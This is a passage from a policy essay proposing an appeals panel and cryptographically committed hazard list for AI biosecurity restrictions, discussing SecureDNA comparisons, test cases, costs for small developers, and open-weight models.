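The developer would first publish the headings and procedure, so that users know where restrictions apply and how to appeal. It would then commit to the list and open the 30 publicly controlled entries. The SecureDNA team expressed a similar view of secrecy when reviewers of its system raised the risk to its database. The team replied that most known hazards are already in public documents, and that secrecy matters mainly for the few new ones.

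The panel comes next, and it needs the power to remove or narrow an entry, because otherwise appeals to it could not change the result. SecureDNA has no equivalent. Its design would let scientists add newly discovered hazards without anyone holding the complete list in readable form. This protects the secret very well, but nobody could review the list as a whole.

Once the panel has decided enough appeals, the developer would publish totals, merging small fields so that no count points to a single topic. Each entry would also have a review date on which the panel decides whether to open it. If the panel misses the date, the entry should stay secret, because it cannot be made secret again once opened. The developer should publish the number of overdue reviews so that the panel cannot keep entries secret indefinitely by doing nothing.

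The whole arrangement would reveal more than the headings alone. Suppose the misuser gets one appeal a year and each of the ten panel members has a 0.5% chance of leaking the list. She can expect about 1.6 danger points in the first year. If a leak would also tell her which topic is worst, she can expect 3.8, more than she would get from the sixteen narrow headings. The panel could reduce this risk by giving the full reasons for each entry to only two or three members.

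### Three cases

The vaccine researcher does reasonably well. After the classifier diverts her request on topic 17, she learns which heading applies and sends the panel an account of her experiment. The panel uses the commitment to confirm that the entry predates her complaint, and a virologist on the panel examines the reasons for the entry.

She may still lose the argument about the rule. Anthropic uses live vaccines as an example of why beneficial and harmful work are hard to separate, since vaccine makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Proving that her purpose is good would not show that the same answer is safe to give everyone. The panel might therefore keep the entry and give her an exemption, similar to SecureDNA's exemption tokens. In its designers' example, a laboratory developing a poultry vaccine has a token that lets all its members order the relevant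 DNA without a new review each time.

The exemption would solve her problem but leave the rule in place for a student who asks the same question but cannot pass the identity check. If the panel did remove topic 17, the developer would still have to revise and retrain the classifier, and Anthropic's last revision took several weeks.

A training-data filter is harder to handle because users get no notice of what the model never learned. As with Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development, nobody can object until the developer discloses the filter. In the first layer, the developer would therefore have to announce every training-data filter and the fields it affects. The developer could also commit to a list of the removed documents before training. A professional society could then ask the panel whether the filter had removed a standard textbook.

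The panel would have little to judge the filter against. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reported that, according to Johns Hopkins biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, no expert-backed framework clearly identifies which biological datasets pose meaningful risks. Some developers have voluntarily left out virology data. Even if an appeal succeeded, the change might have to wait for the next model, and a filter that nobody had noticed would not show up in the appeal statistics.

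Last, suppose a government wants to suppress research that embarrasses it and presses the developer to add topic 600. Critics feared that governments would press Apple in the same way to add to its secret list of illegal images. If topic 600 lies outside the four headings, the panel will see at once that it doesn't belong. If it falls under one of them, the panel has to recognise that the stated hazard is a pretext. Blocked researchers could help by appealing, but they wouldn't know that the entry was new.

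The arrangement fails if the government can also choose the panel's members or order them to keep quiet. It may also fail if the developer blocks topic 600 through the classifier and never lists it, because the panel's copy of the list would then be accurate but incomplete. Test requests from outside scientific societies might reveal the block if one of them happened to include the topic. Drawing members from several countries would make it harder for one government to control the panel, although some governments might refuse to let foreigners read the list.

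### The cost for small developers

A small company may be unable to afford all this, though the cryptography is unlikely to be the main expense. SecureDNA's prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run and could screen ten billion base pairs of DNA annually. Its designers estimated that spending $50,000 once on hardware would be enough to screen all DNA synthesis worldwide for five years. Committing to a list of 40 topics should require far less computing.

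Human reviewers cost more. If three reviewers each spend two hours on an appeal at $150 an hour (invented figures), each appeal costs $900. A large developer with 500 appeals a year would pay $450,000. A small one with 20 would pay only $18,000, but it would also have to recruit and vet a panel, store the list securely and keep experts available for the occasional case.

Several developers could share these fixed costs. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers of biological AI tools who manage access properly, and that they pay for new shared platforms where necessary. Funders could support a shared appeals panel in a similar way. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab could conceivably host the panel. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and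 Anthropic. The article does not suggest this role, and critics might doubt the independence of a panel funded by companies whose decisions it reviewed.

Sharing the panel is safer than sharing the list. If every developer used the same 40 entries, one leak would expose them all, and a researcher wrongly blocked by one company would be blocked by the others too. A developer whose model gives little help with dangerous biology could adopt only the first layer and a simple complaints process, since its boundary would have less to protect.

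### Models that anyone can download

The other objection is that a successful appeal cannot change a model whose weights are already public. If a panel later decides that a training-data filter removed harmless virology, the old copies will still lack it.

This is less serious than it first appears, because the developer can release a corrected version and users with enough skill can add the missing knowledge by training the model further. Pannu warns that outsiders can also fine-tune a model on sensitive data that its developer deliberately left out.

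If the developer loosens the boundary after an appeal and then discovers that topic 17 was dangerous, it can restore the restriction on a hosted model within days, but it cannot remove the knowledge from downloaded copies. Pannu says that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, so a decision that looks safe at release may look wrong a year later.

A developer that plans an open release should therefore hear challenges before it publishes the weights. It could announce the headings and the training-data filter, give scientific societies three months to object, and let the panel decide while the developer can still change the model. If the panel is divided on an entry, the developer could keep the restriction in the open version and offer the missing capability only through a hosted one. Few individual researchers would take part, because people seldom object to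 a block they haven't yet experienced.
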